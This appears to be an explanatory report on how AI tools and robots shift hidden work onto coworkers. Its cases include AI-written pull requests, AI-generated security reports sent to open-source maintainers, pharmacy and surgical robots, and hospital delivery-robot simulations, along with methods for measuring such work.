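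Company data show longer waits and less checking, two of the outcomes in the invented team. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, used data from 22,000 developers to compare each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that the median time in review rose by 441.5 per cent, while the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3 per cent. Reviewers did not necessarily work five times as much, because most of a long review can be waiting. Other things may also have changed between the two periods.

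*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analysed 1,154 posts by developers on the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News. One team reported receiving 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers. If each took half an hour to review, every reviewer would spend two and a half hours a day on them. Another reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Others said their colleagues were relying on them to work out what to ask the AI next.

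Baltes and colleagues searched for the phrase "AI slop" and excluded a thread about using AI successfully, so their sample consists largely of complaints. It is more useful for showing how teams respond than for measuring how much work AI leaves to colleagues. Some teams refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines, or require authors to review their own code first. Some open-source projects limit how many pull requests outsiders can have open, or have stopped accepting pull requests. These rules protect reviewers, but they can also shut out a newcomer with a good contribution.

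### What curl did about AI-written bug reports

Maintainers also have to check reports of security flaws. They can leave an ordinary suggestion for later, but ignoring a real flaw could expose users to attack. Many projects therefore promise to investigate security reports quickly, and some pay a reward, called a bug bounty, for valid ones.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty in January 2026. AI-generated reports had taken up their time without producing valid findings, according to Baltes and colleagues. Maintainers of the logging software Log4j and the game engine Godot described similar problems with AI-generated contributions. Ending the bounty removed an incentive to submit unchecked reports in bulk, but it also ended payments to people who found real flaws.

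On 26 October 2026, curl stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and began requiring public posts, citing an "avalanche" of reports, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German website about AI. Private reporting had given the maintainers a chance to fix a flaw before attackers heard of it.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that maintainers no longer owe vulnerability reports special treatment. When he led the security team for the programming language Go, he taught new members to acknowledge reports quickly, keep the reporter informed and give credit, because the reporter had offered rare expertise and kept the flaw secret. Now maintainers and attackers can both find the same flaws by running an AI model. The scarce resource is the judgement to tell which flaws are real, which a stranger's report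 doesn't supply. Ending the special treatment would spare maintainers much of the correspondence, but they would still have to decide which flaws to fix.

### Real flaws, found faster than anyone fixes them

Bad reports are only part of the problem. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and lists them in a public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, describes an analysis of the ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck.

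| Findings as of 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings claimed by Anthropic | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| – Duplicates | 1,654 |
| – Withdrawn | 419 |
| – Not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| – Reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| – Marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had been told about roughly 22 more flaws for every one marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger had grown by 4,613 findings since early September, while fixes had risen by only 15.

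The ledger may make the maintainers look slower than they were. KIberblick checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's dashboard and found 629 flaws for which maintainers had published a fix, whether or not they had replied to the report. Even with this higher figure, only about 12 per cent of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic counted as reported across 680 projects had a published fix. KIberblick also points out that VulnCheck sells data on security flaws and advertises its products at the end of its article.

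Most of the findings that anyone checked seem to have been real. Anthropic reports that 94.2 per cent of the 6,376 findings reviewed by outside security firms were valid, but this figure counts duplicates as valid and covers only about a sixth of all findings. The model also tended to exaggerate how serious the flaws were. In one analysis cited by KIberblick, it rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. A maintainer may put off other work to deal with an overrated flaw that could have waited.

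A valid AI-generated security report differs from workslop because the flaw it describes already existed. Withholding it would save the maintainer some time but leave users exposed, and attackers with similar models might find the flaw anyway. The report still creates urgent work for the maintainer, who is often a volunteer with no more hours than before. Accurate output can therefore overload the people who receive it if nobody pays for the work that follows.

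Anthropic also ran short of people to check its findings. In October it said it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws from scanning open-source software but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. It launched a scanner that maintainers could ask to use, and sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to those who had asked to receive everything. These maintainers had agreed to do the checking, which is fairer than sending them large numbers of unsolicited reports, but the work still moved from Anthropic to them.

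Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, said in November that he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. By VulnCheck's count, curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to be assessed. About three-quarters of the reports it had assessed were therefore not vulnerabilities. One project's experience can't establish how accurate the scanner is overall, but it shows that a project may have to reject most of the reports it checks even when the scanner's average accuracy is high.

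### Can AI take over some of the checking?

AI can also save reviewers some time. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites research finding that developers at Google used edits generated by machine learning to address 7.5 per cent of reviewers' comments. This directly saves time for the author, who has less to rewrite, but the reviewer may also get a corrected version sooner. Stenberg also used Anthropic's scanner and other tools to help assess the reports the company had sent him.

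AI tools that review code on their own have a weaker record. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) analysed 3,109 pull requests by agents. Projects merged 45 per cent of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68 per cent of those reviewed only by people. Authors or agents abandoned 35 per cent of the AI-reviewed ones and 22 per cent of the human-reviewed ones. People may have chosen to review the more promising changes, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers also examined the comments on 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that were closed without merging. In 60 per cent of these, fewer than about a third of the comments were useful. Whoever decides on the change also has to sort through such comments.

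The sender can also do more of the checking. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. KIberblick, a smaller scanning service, says it verifies every finding and includes evidence that the maintainer can reproduce. By its own account, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them, though a few reports per project are easier to handle than a large number. Checking each finding takes KIberblick time and limits how many it can send, so unchecked findings build up with the sender instead of the maintainer.

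## Why does the extra work fall on some coworkers and not on others?

The person who chose an automated system is rarely the one who has to load the robot, restart the printer or check the AI's bug report. At least seven explanations are possible for who does this work, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Possible explanation | Who should get the extra work |
|---|---|
| Physical closeness | Whoever is nearest the machine, whatever their rank |
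| Being easy to interrupt | People whom others can easily reach, even if the fault is someone else's job |
| Low status | The lowest-ranking group, even when someone senior is nearer |
| Gendered expectations | Women more often than men in the same job, because colleagues expect women to help |
| No say in the purchase | Groups that took no part in choosing and setting up the system |
| Separate budgets | People whose wages come out of a different budget from the one that shows the saving |
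| Nobody responsible | Whoever happens to be there when the system fails |

Many jobs fit several explanations. A kitchen worker who frees a stuck robot may be standing next to it, rank low in the hospital and have had no part in buying it. Comparing groups that work around the same machine helps separate these explanations, because differences in equipment can't account for differences between the groups.

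### A pharmacy robot and three groups of staff

*Reconfiguring Boundary Relations* (Barrett and colleagues, 2011) makes this comparison in two British hospital pharmacies. Each had installed a robot that stores about 10,000 packs of medicine and fetches them with a mechanical arm. The researchers observed the pharmacies for 20 days and did 41 interviews.

Each pharmacy had about 12 full-time staff. Pharmacists, who have at least four years of university education, check prescriptions. Technicians, who have at least two years of college training, do most of the labelling and collecting. Assistants, who need no training, put deliveries away and take bulk supplies to the wards. The robot was mainly meant to collect medicines for patients' prescriptions, so the pharmacists and technicians were the deploying users.

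The pharmacy robot's arm could move only one item at a time, and its software put prescriptions first, ward orders second and loading last. Ward orders and loading were both the assistants' work, so the assistants had to wait while trolleys of stock piled up. At one pharmacy, an assistant had to start at seven in the morning instead of nine. To reduce the backlog, the chief technician moved some stock back to ordinary shelves, but the assistants then had to keep track of stock in two places. They sometimes missed breaks or worked late.

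A large ward order could delay the prescriptions too. After a technician complained that 40 boxes of eye ointment had kept the robot busy for minutes, a pharmacist limited orders to nine of any one item, and the limit was working by the next day. The assistants placed most of the large orders, so they had to collect them by hand.

Technicians also got extra work. They cleared jams, dealt with system errors every morning and took over some of the reprogramming. But they went on training courses for it, enjoyed the challenge and became harder to replace. One pharmacist said the pharmacy would be stuck if the chief technician left. The pharmacists gained time for research and for patients on the wards. Dispensing became more efficient overall and error rates fell.

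Closeness to the robot only partly explains who gets the extra work. The assistants worked behind the robot and were the first to see the arm stop, but they did not have the password to fix it. One had to walk to the front of the pharmacy to fetch a technician, who cleared the fault in about five seconds. It was the fifth time that day. Another assistant said the passwords made her feel like a "second-class citizen".

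Low status also doesn't predict the amount of extra work very well, since the technicians took on plenty, but it predicts the kind of work better. Technicians got repairs they could learn from, while assistants got waiting, walking and closer supervision. When the robot began dispensing some wrong medicines, technicians and pharmacists assumed that the assistants were loading it badly and watched them closely. The cause appeared to be the software, and nobody had solved the problem by the end of the fieldwork.

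The evidence best fits the explanation that extra work falls on coworkers who have no say in the automation. Pharmacists and technicians visited the manufacturer together and met for months to plan the robot, but the assistants took no part. The assistants then waited months for a longer feed belt, which let them line up as many as 60 items and leave the robot to store them. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because a manufacturer can't build a belt as quickly as a pharmacist can change a setting. But a pharmacy manager said of the assistants, "We forgot about them," and admitted that senior staff had been happy to let another improvement wait because its absence did not affect them.

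Barrett and colleagues suggest that the outcome could have been quite different if the assistants had attended the meetings or received training and access. That is plausible, but neither pharmacy tried it. The assistants had both the lowest rank and no say, so the comparison can't show whether rank or lack of say explains the extra work. The second pharmacy is not much of an independent test, since the two shared a chief pharmacist and exchanged software fixes.

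### When the surgeon leaves the operating table

The da Vinci surgical robot is a better test of closeness because it moves the surgeon away from the patient. The surgeon sits at a console, looks at a magnified image and uses hand controls to move instruments on robotic arms, while a nurse stays at the operating table.

Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman (2020), in *Losing Touch*, studied the da Vinci surgical robot for 25 months. They found that the team redistributed tasks and that some roles came to include new knowledge and specialisms over time. The scrub nurse traditionally hands the surgeon instruments. Sergeeva (2025), in *Robots in our Midst*, reports that the nurse now had to monitor and service the robot, keep its arms clear of other equipment and learn enough surgical skill to step in for the absent surgeon.

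The nurse's rank had not changed beforehand, but the surgeon had moved away from the table. This is good evidence that closeness to the table affects who gets the extra work. Being easy to interrupt may also have mattered. Surgeons compared the console to a video game, and one said that while operating, "the rest of the world is a bit away". A nurse who notices two of the robot's arms about to collide can act faster than a surgeon who is watching a screen.

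Surgeons also had to adapt to the da Vinci robot. Cheatle, Pelikan and colleagues (2019) followed surgical teams using it at two teaching hospitals. Their paper, *Sensing (Co)operations*, describes how surgeons and their colleagues adjusted together to changes in what each could see and touch.

The nurses gained skills, and Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman report shifts in status within the team. But more responsibility is not always a promotion, and the researchers do not say whether the nurses got more pay or more time to learn what they needed.

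Trainee surgeons in the same operating rooms lost work. In open surgery, a surgeon needs other people's hands, so a trainee learns by doing more and more of the operation. Matt Beane explains on Robohub that the da Vinci lets one surgeon do most of the operation alone. He told UC Santa Barbara, where he teaches, that trainees get "ten to twenty times less practice".

Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2018) combines two years of fieldwork at five hospitals with interviews at 13 leading teaching hospitals. He watched 94 operations at the five hospitals, totaling 478 hours, according to *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He found that the approved way of training, which worked well in open surgery, failed in robotic surgery because trainees had so little to do. One trainee told him that losing control of the robot was "like a kid sitting in the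 corner with a dunce cap".

Only a few trainees learned robotic surgery well, and they did it by bending the rules, with some, for example, concentrating on it unusually early in their education. Beane calls this "shadow learning" because it happens out of sight and hospitals tolerate it for its results. The others struggled but were still legally allowed to perform robotic surgery when they finished training, as he wrote in an article carried by Medical Xpress (2018).

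Trainees who lose practice have to learn elsewhere, and patients and colleagues may bear the risk if they don't. The lost practice is not itself shifted work, and if a researcher counted minutes, the trainees would even appear to have gained time. Beane collected his data only on the da Vinci surgical robot and mostly in urology, so trainees may lose less practice in other kinds of surgery.

The nurse got more work and the trainee got less because the robot could do the trainee's manual work, but the surgeon still needed someone standing beside the patient. The nurse and trainee were both in the room, so closeness can't explain the difference.

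### What men and women made of a hospital robot

Gendered expectations are harder to test. The most relevant study, by Siino and Hinds, followed the arrival of a delivery robot at a community hospital in Northern California. *Gender and Robots* (Widder, 2022) summarises it. Siino and Hinds spent about 100 hours observing and interviewing people, mainly in a male-led group responsible for acquiring and setting up the robot.

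Men in engineering and senior administration mostly saw the robot as a machine and used words such as "vehicle" and "computer". Women who ran departments such as admissions and medical records talked about it as if it were a man, sometimes before they had seen it. So did women who worked in food service or as pharmacy technicians. Siino and Hinds speculated that these women thought of the robot as outside their control, although they could give it tasks. The nurses, mostly women, saw it as a toy for the senior men who had acquired it and did not expect it to reduce their workload.

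Neither rank nor gender alone can explain this pattern. The female directors saw the robot in much the same way as the women in food service, and Widder reports that lower-status men tended to share the women's feeling that the robot was out of their control.

But none of this shows who did the extra work. A nurse who thinks a robot is a toy may refuse to help it, or may end up rescuing it every day. To test whether gendered expectations explain who gets the work, researchers would have to compare how often colleagues ask men and women in the same job for help, and how often each group agrees. Until someone does this, the idea that women get the extra work because people expect them to be helpful remains a reasonable guess.

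In the abstract for a *CMU talk* (2005), Hinds argued that people start making sense of a new machine before it arrives. They take a position in public, justify it and then keep acting on it, which affects how they use the machine later. This fits the pharmacies, where the technicians were looking forward to a more professional role before the robot was running, while the assistants expected little from the robot. If Hinds is right, leaving a group out of the planning can affect its attitude to the machine as well as the machine's settings.

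### Whose budget, and whose responsibility

The people who buy a robot often don't work with it. Riek (2017), in *Healthcare Robotics*, puts administrators, who may buy robots, in a separate group from the clinicians and cleaners who use them, and recommends involving all these groups in decisions where possible. When the buyer and the affected coworkers also have separate budgets, the buyer may never see what the extra work costs.

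Delivery robots in Seoul show how automation at one business can shift work onto staff at another. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) did more than 120 hours of fieldwork in two districts and interviewed owners and staff from 15 shops and restaurants. Human delivery riders had walked in and picked up their orders. The robots waited outside, so staff had to carry the food out and load it. Staff also had to watch a separate app and, if an order did not fit in one robot, call another and split the order between them. A worker alone at the counter complained that the app kept vibrating and flashing.

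Riders used to collect orders, but with the robots, the shop's staff did this work on the shop's time. One owner still said that taking part "doesn't cost us anything". The separate-budgets explanation would predict that such work goes unnoticed, because the shop gets no bill for the minutes staff spend loading. Closeness also predicts that the work would fall on the staff, since they are there when the robot arrives. However, field operators followed the robots along their routes, so the staff were not always the only people nearby.

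The study does not measure how much time or money was transferred. The evidence from the pharmacies does not settle the question either, because the pharmacists, technicians and assistants all worked in the same department.

Organisations can also leave it unclear who should deal with a breakdown. *Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (Gomez-Beldarrain, Alfrink and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine people who choose and test automation at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. They usually worked out the roles of ground staff, including who would handle disruptions, only after proving that the technology worked. One said that planning these details with many experts would be wasted effort if the technology failed. Another thought the details came "too late in the game".

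The airport's innovation staff differed on how to plan for breakdowns. For a self-driving wheelchair, the airport had trained 26 employees to use it and reset it after a malfunction. Another interviewee thought a technology would need a fallback only if it was not proven enough. If the airport followed that view, whoever was nearby would presumably have to deal with the first breakdown. The researchers interviewed innovation staff rather than ground workers, so the interviews show how breakdowns can end up with nobody assigned to handle them, but not who then does the work.

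Putting someone in charge worked well in Odense, where one technical manager looked after the hospital's robots. It was not enough in the pharmacies, where technicians were responsible for keeping the robot running but not for how long the assistants waited, or in the Swedish clinics, where patients still tended to take technical problems to the nurses.

People can also overlook the work of someone in a named role. In *The Invisible Work of Robotic Surgery*, Vermeulen, Caldwell and colleagues (2026) describe how the maker of the Mako surgical robot requires hospitals to have a specialist on hand. They argue that people who think of robotic surgery as a surgeon working with a robot can overlook the coordination that these specialists do.

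### Isn't this just the division of labour?

Organisations exist partly to divide work, so moving a task to somebody else is not in itself unfair. A surgeon who washed the instruments would treat fewer patients. A pharmacist who spends the morning taking boxes off shelves has less time to advise patients going home with new drugs. If an assistant can load a robot for less money, the hospital may benefit even if loading takes longer than the old job did.

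Sometimes the person who gets the task is better placed to do it. The scrub nurse can see the robotic arms and reach the patient, and having the surgeon leave the console each time would be slower and perhaps more dangerous. Some machines leave coworkers with little extra to do. Sergeeva describes a restaurant with more than 70 workers where robots carried dishes to the tables. The robots interrupted people by moving slowly and stopping at obstacles, but they provided most of the promised benefits, including relief from some of the heavy work. Management bought six more after the first trial.

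The pharmacies strongly support this side. Patients benefited from fewer errors, pharmacists had more time for the wards, and technicians got more interesting jobs. Even the assistants' work became easier once the feed belt arrived. A manager who rejected the robot because loading was slow at first would have given up these benefits.

This is a good argument against treating every shift of work as harmful, but it doesn't justify everything that happened in the pharmacies. Managers can know that a shift is efficient only if they count the burden on the people who receive the work, and these managers had not noticed it. The password rule was inefficient because it turned a five-second repair into a walk for the assistant and an interruption for the technician, who earned more. There may have been a safety reason to keep untrained people away from the arm, but the pharmacy could have trained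 them.

A shift is easier to defend when it meets five conditions:

- **Recognised:** managers know about the work and subtract it from the claimed saving.
- **Staffed:** somebody has time for it, because the organisation has hired more people or dropped other tasks.
- **Paid:** wages cover the extra hours and any new skill.
- **Within competence:** the worker has the training and the permissions to finish the job.
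- **Open to refusal:** the worker can turn it down or hand it back without punishment.

The first two mainly concern whether the shift is efficient, and the others whether it is fair. Refusal is the most difficult because employees can't normally decline a reasonable duty. A more realistic standard is that they can refuse when overloaded or when they think the task is unsafe, and that somebody then has to change the arrangement.

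| Who got the work | Recognised | Staffed | Paid | Within competence | Open to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy technicians, robot repairs | Yes | Probably, since the robot did much of their collecting | Unknown | Yes, after training | Unknown |
| Pharmacy assistants, loading | Late | No | Unknown | Yes, but not allowed to clear jams | Apparently not |
| Scrub nurses, tending the surgical robot | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | They had to acquire new skills | Unknown |
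| Seoul shop staff, loading | Partly | Not always | Unknown | Yes | By the owner |
| Duke nurses, sepsis calls | Yes, except for checking charts | On top of other duties | Unknown | Yes, but they could not explain the score | Unclear |
| Odense technical manager, robot repairs | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably |

The Odense manager comes closest to meeting all five conditions. The pharmacy technicians also benefited from the change, but they may have done more skilled work for the same wage. Most of these cases lack information about pay, so it is hard to judge whether they were fair.

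In Seoul, mainly the owners had the right to refuse robot orders. Some stopped accepting them at busy times, which also protected their staff. Others took part for the publicity, and one found it hard to say no because the robot company's employees were regular customers. The person loading the robot may have had no choice either way.

Meeting one condition does not make up for missing another. The open-source maintainers who asked Anthropic for its unverified reports could have declined them, but many maintainers are volunteers whom nobody pays to check reports. Hospitals do pay doctors for the time they spend entering their own drug orders, but this moves clerical work to more expensive staff, so it needs a different justification, such as fewer errors.

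Some of the missing conditions would have been easy to meet. The pharmacies could have invited an assistant to the planning meetings and taught the others to clear a simple jam, which would also have saved the technician five trips to the back of the pharmacy in one day.

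## How can shifted work be measured?

Managers can subtract extra work from a claimed saving only if someone has measured that work among the coworkers who do it. Several ordinary research methods can measure this work, but researchers have mostly applied them to the people who use the system.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | Short, interrupted and unofficial tasks, and the reasons for them | How common they are beyond a few people and shifts |
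| Time-and-motion study | Minutes per task, for each role with an observer | Roles and shifts without an observer, and often tasks done simultaneously |
| Software logs | Actions on a screen, for months at a time | Walking, lifting, waiting and most conversation |
| Workload questionnaire | How demanding the work felt | Minutes, and where the extra load came from |
| Injury and overtime records | Harm and long hours that the employer records | Tasks that people skip or put off during a shift |
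| Staggered or randomized rollout | Whether the system caused a change | Changes in any role that nobody recorded |

### Watching people at work

In shadowing, a researcher follows one person closely, often for a whole shift, and asks questions along the way. *Actual clinical leadership*, a study of charge nurses and on-call doctors in an emergency department, describes shadowing as a way to capture work that is brief, fragmented and often interrupted. In *If not us, then who?*, a study of a rural health service, shadowing let the researchers observe parts of nurses' work that are hard to put into words and that people often call trivial.

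People may behave differently when a researcher follows them at work, and a researcher can follow only a few people. For *Understanding students' participation in physiotherapy and nursing work settings*, a researcher who observed seven workplaces asked people afterwards how normal their day had been. That is a sensible check, but it can't show how often what the researcher saw happens elsewhere.

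A time-and-motion study, in which an observer records each task and how long it takes, is more systematic. To detect shifted work, observers have to watch both roles at once. In *Understanding Nursing Workflow for Inpatient Education Delivery*, one observer followed a nurse for two hours while another followed a patient care technician on the same unit. The study was about patient education rather than automation, but the same design could show whether saving a nurse time added to the technician's work. The Munich robot trial could not show this because it observed only one nurse per shift.

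Timing two roles can change the conclusion even when the observers don't work in pairs. *Effects of computerized provider order entry and nursing documentation on workflow* (2008) timed doctors and nurses in an emergency department before and after it introduced electronic ordering and nursing notes. Nurses' time on the computer rose from 9.5 to 25.7 per cent, but their time on paper fell from 16.5 to 1.8 per cent, so computer time mostly replaced paper time. Doctors' time on computer and paper combined rose from 30.0 to 38.9 per cent. They spent more time retrieving information from the record and less time interacting with nurses and patients.

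A department can change for reasons other than the automation between two rounds of observation, so a comparison group helps. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of an electronic medication management system*, observed 129 doctors and nurses for 633 hours on four wards of a Sydney hospital, some with a new electronic drug system and some without. Relative to the wards without it, the system made no significant difference to the share of time doctors or nurses spent on direct care or drug-related tasks, but nurses on the wards with the system spent less time with doctors than before. This is good evidence against a large shift between those two roles, but the study did not time pharmacists or clerks.

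Such controls are uncommon. *The impact of electronic prescribing systems on healthcare professionals' working practices*, a systematic review, found six papers on how long drug-related tasks took, but only one had a controlled before-and-after design. Observers can also influence the result. In *From Remote Monitoring to Actionable Care*, one consultant did all the timing before and after a dialysis clinic system arrived, and knew which phase each measurement came from.

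Observers can miss shifted work because of practical limits. For *Nursing Workload and Optimal Staffing in Medical and Surgical Wards*, observers worked only day and evening shifts and could not separately time the second of two tasks that a nurse did at once. They would struggle to record a nurse freeing a stuck robot while talking to a patient's relative, and would miss any nurse who freed one at night.

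### Software logs

Hospital record systems keep an audit log of who did what and when. *Association Between Electronic Health Record–Based Nursing Workload and Turnover* used log entries that also identified the patient, and matched them to the times when nurses clocked in and out to measure six weeks of shifts without an observer.

Software logs can be more reliable than workers' own estimates for measuring time spent on screen work. *Technological innovation for workload allocation in nursing care management* summarises a study of 79 nurses in Pittsburgh whose estimates of the time they spent on charting and direct care differed from what observers recorded. For charting, the times in the software log matched the observers' records.

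Logs are much less reliable for measuring work done away from the screen. *Exploration of Electronic Health Record Patterns of Emergency Physicians* notes that they probably understate the time doctors spend on patients, because a doctor can treat someone without touching the record. *A Scalable and Extensible Logical Data Model* makes a similar point about nursing. When work moves between roles, this gap can make the software look better than it is. For example, if a doctor saves two minutes of typing but a nurse spends two minutes on the telephone clarifying the order, the log records only the doctor's saving.

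Logs and surveys can also give different results for the same people. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) followed 79 clinicians in Hawaii who tried an AI scribe for three months. The number who reported spending at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours fell from 25 before the trial to six afterwards. In the logs, the 45 heaviest users spent 13.6 fewer minutes a day writing notes, but their time on records outside working hours fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

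Harvey and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have misjudged the time, though the survey included lighter users whom the log analysis left out. Neither the survey nor the log analysis covered anyone who read the notes, which became 7 per cent longer.

### Asking how hard the work was

The usual workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA in the 1980s. People rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), they normally do this after the task.

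Workload ratings can reveal a burden that a stopwatch would miss, such as the strain of expecting an interruption. But *Investigating the Task Load of Investigating the Task Load in Visualization Studies* (2025) cites a warning that a single combined score can hide the individual factors. If a robot spares a nurse some walking but keeps calling for help, physical demand may fall while frustration rises, leaving the total unchanged. Ratings also depend on memory, a weakness that *Workflow interruption and nurses’ mental workload in electronic health record tasks* acknowledges.

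A bigger problem for measuring shifted work is that the questionnaire may not reach the coworkers who take on that work. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* found 21 studies that used this questionnaire or similar ones. Doctors took part in 19 of them and nurses in only three, and the review excluded administrative staff from the start. One of the studies that included nurses looked at sepsis alerts and found that the average NASA-TLX score rose from 43 to 57.

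Even that rise doesn't show that work moved between roles, since work intensification would raise the score too. Researchers would also have to ask what each person started doing because of the system and who used to do it.

### Injury and overtime records

Employers already keep injury records, so they can cover thousands of people over several years. To use them to measure shifted work, an investigator would also need the injured person's role and the task they were doing, which the Amazon warehouse data did not include. Injury records can also be slow to reveal shifted work, because a new task can take up time every day for months before it hurts anyone.

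Overtime captures shifted work only when that work makes people stay late. A nurse who skips a break to help a robot, or turns a patient an hour later than planned, may still leave on time.

### Rollouts with a comparison group

In a staggered rollout, some groups get the system before others, and the groups still waiting serve as a comparison. Choosing the order at random makes it less likely that the most eager or best-staffed groups go first. Such a trial can show that the system caused a change, but only for the people whose work the trial records.

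In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms, with half the workers randomly chosen to receive Microsoft's Copilot. Software logs showed that workers offered the tool spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the comparison group. The logs did not include the content of messages, and the median worker had only one close coworker with access. The trial therefore provides strong evidence that users saved time on email, but it does not show whether recipients took longer to deal with what users sent.

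Randomizing individuals can also make shifted work look like a benefit. If a worker with the tool saves an hour and a colleague in the comparison group loses an hour correcting the result, comparing the two shows a gain of two hours, even though together they saved no time.

Randomizing whole wards or teams reduces this problem, because more of the people who handle the output are in the same group as the person who sent it. *eRegTime, Efficiency of Health Information Management Using an Electronic Registry* describes a plan to time staff in such a trial, in primary care clinics that adopt an electronic register for mothers and children. The clinics will have used the register for a median of 20 months before observers arrive, so early confusion should not affect the results.

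### A simulated hospital with two robots

A simulation can compare ways of running a system that would be too slow or disruptive to test on a ward. In *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) built one from 33,079 real transport requests at the University Medical Center Freiburg in Germany. Each simulated day repeated the requests from one of 92 recorded days, which averaged about 360 requests each. The hospital had two delivery robots, with 8 transporters on the night shift, 30 on the day shift and 24 on the evening shift. Transporters carried items by hand and, in some versions, also loaded, unloaded and cleaned the robots. In other versions, a local worker stationed at each location did some or all of the loading, unloading and cleaning.

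The simulation measures released staff time, which is the time saved minus the time spent on support work. The values that Siwek and Świetlicka assumed are enough to calculate this for one blood sample.

| Staff time, in minutes | Carried by a transporter | Carried by a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the sample | *a* | *a* |
| Loading | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Coordinating with the robot | – | 2.1 |
| Fixing faults, on average | – | 0.24 |
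| Carrying the sample | *w* | – |
| Second worker walking to the robot | – | *b* |
| Receiving | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cleaning the robot | – | 2.0 |

The average for faults comes from a 2 per cent chance of a fault that takes 12 minutes to fix. Loading, receiving and the first walk cancel out, assuming that the first worker is equally far away in both cases and that whoever receives the sample also cleans the robot. That leaves:

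released staff time = *w* − *b* − 4.3 minutes

The robot therefore saves staff time only if carrying the sample would take longer than 4.3 minutes plus the second worker's walk. At the assumed walking speed of 72 metres a minute, a worker covers just over 300 metres in 4.3 minutes, ignoring lifts and congestion. A robot carrying medication needs no cleaning afterwards, so it saves time on trips longer than about 170 metres plus the second worker's walk.

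Siwek and Świetlicka describe the Freiburg routes in a companion paper, *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026). The median route is 298 metres, which would be slightly too short for a robot to save time on a blood sample if the route were on one floor. But 88 per cent of routes involve a lift, and the median trip takes a person about 7.5 minutes. On such a trip the robot saves 3.2 minutes if the second worker is already at the destination, and nothing if that worker has to walk 3.2 minutes to get there.

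### When the robots called for help

Siwek and Świetlicka tested several rules for assigning each request to a robot or a person. The support-aware rule forecast how loading, receiving and cleaning would occupy staff and delay other deliveries, then chose the option with the least predicted lateness. Another rule made the same forecast but left out the support work. A third sent robots at random, at a rate chosen to match the support-aware rule's number of trips. The availability rule followed the support-aware rule but sent the robot only if suitable workers appeared idle for both loading and receiving.

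| Rule | Robot trips a day | Calls to staff a day | Trips begun with no transporter idle | Released staff minutes a day | Average lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People carry everything | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.968 |
| Support-aware | 2.6 | 6.5 | 46% | 11.9 | 1.081 |
| Random, same number of trips | 2.7 | 6.7 | 18% | 14.2 | 1.121 |
| Forecast without support | 6.6 | 16.5 | 27% | 31.2 | 1.244 |
| Availability | 1.4 | 3.6 | 21% | 6.5 | 0.994 |

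Lateness is measured in minutes per request, and each minute late counts as four for an urgent specimen. The column on idle transporters covers only the versions in which transporters did at least some of the robot support.

The support-aware rule sent a robot when this would reduce lateness, which was mostly when the queue was long and the transporters were busy. The same transporters had to load and unload the robot, so the rule often required their help at the worst time.

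The availability rule nearly halved the number of calls and reduced lateness, mostly by using the robots less. Calls per trip stayed at about two and a half, so each delivery still required as much work from staff. The rule also freed less staff time. Human transport had the lowest average lateness, but its advantage came from the versions in which staff were busy with other duties 80 per cent of the time. When staff were busy 40 per cent of the time or less, the support-aware rule did about as well.

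A version of the support-aware rule that accepted more delay freed 134 minutes of staff time a day. Under this version, robots made 30 trips a day and staff received 72 calls a day, and average lateness rose to 1.421. A hospital that judged its robots only by how much staff time they freed would probably prefer this version, despite the extra interruptions and late deliveries.

### Why the number of trips has to match

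The support-aware rule had lower average lateness than the forecast without support, by 0.163 minutes per request. The rule also made fewer than half as many robot trips, so the improvement may not come from its better forecast. If the average robot trip causes more delay than a human delivery, a hospital can reduce lateness by using its robots less, even without a better forecast.

Comparing rules at the same number of trips separates these explanations. The support-aware rule beat random choice by only 0.040 minutes, or 0.026 after correcting for small differences in the number of trips, which is too little to rule out chance. Measured against random choice, almost all the benefit of the better forecast came from making fewer trips.

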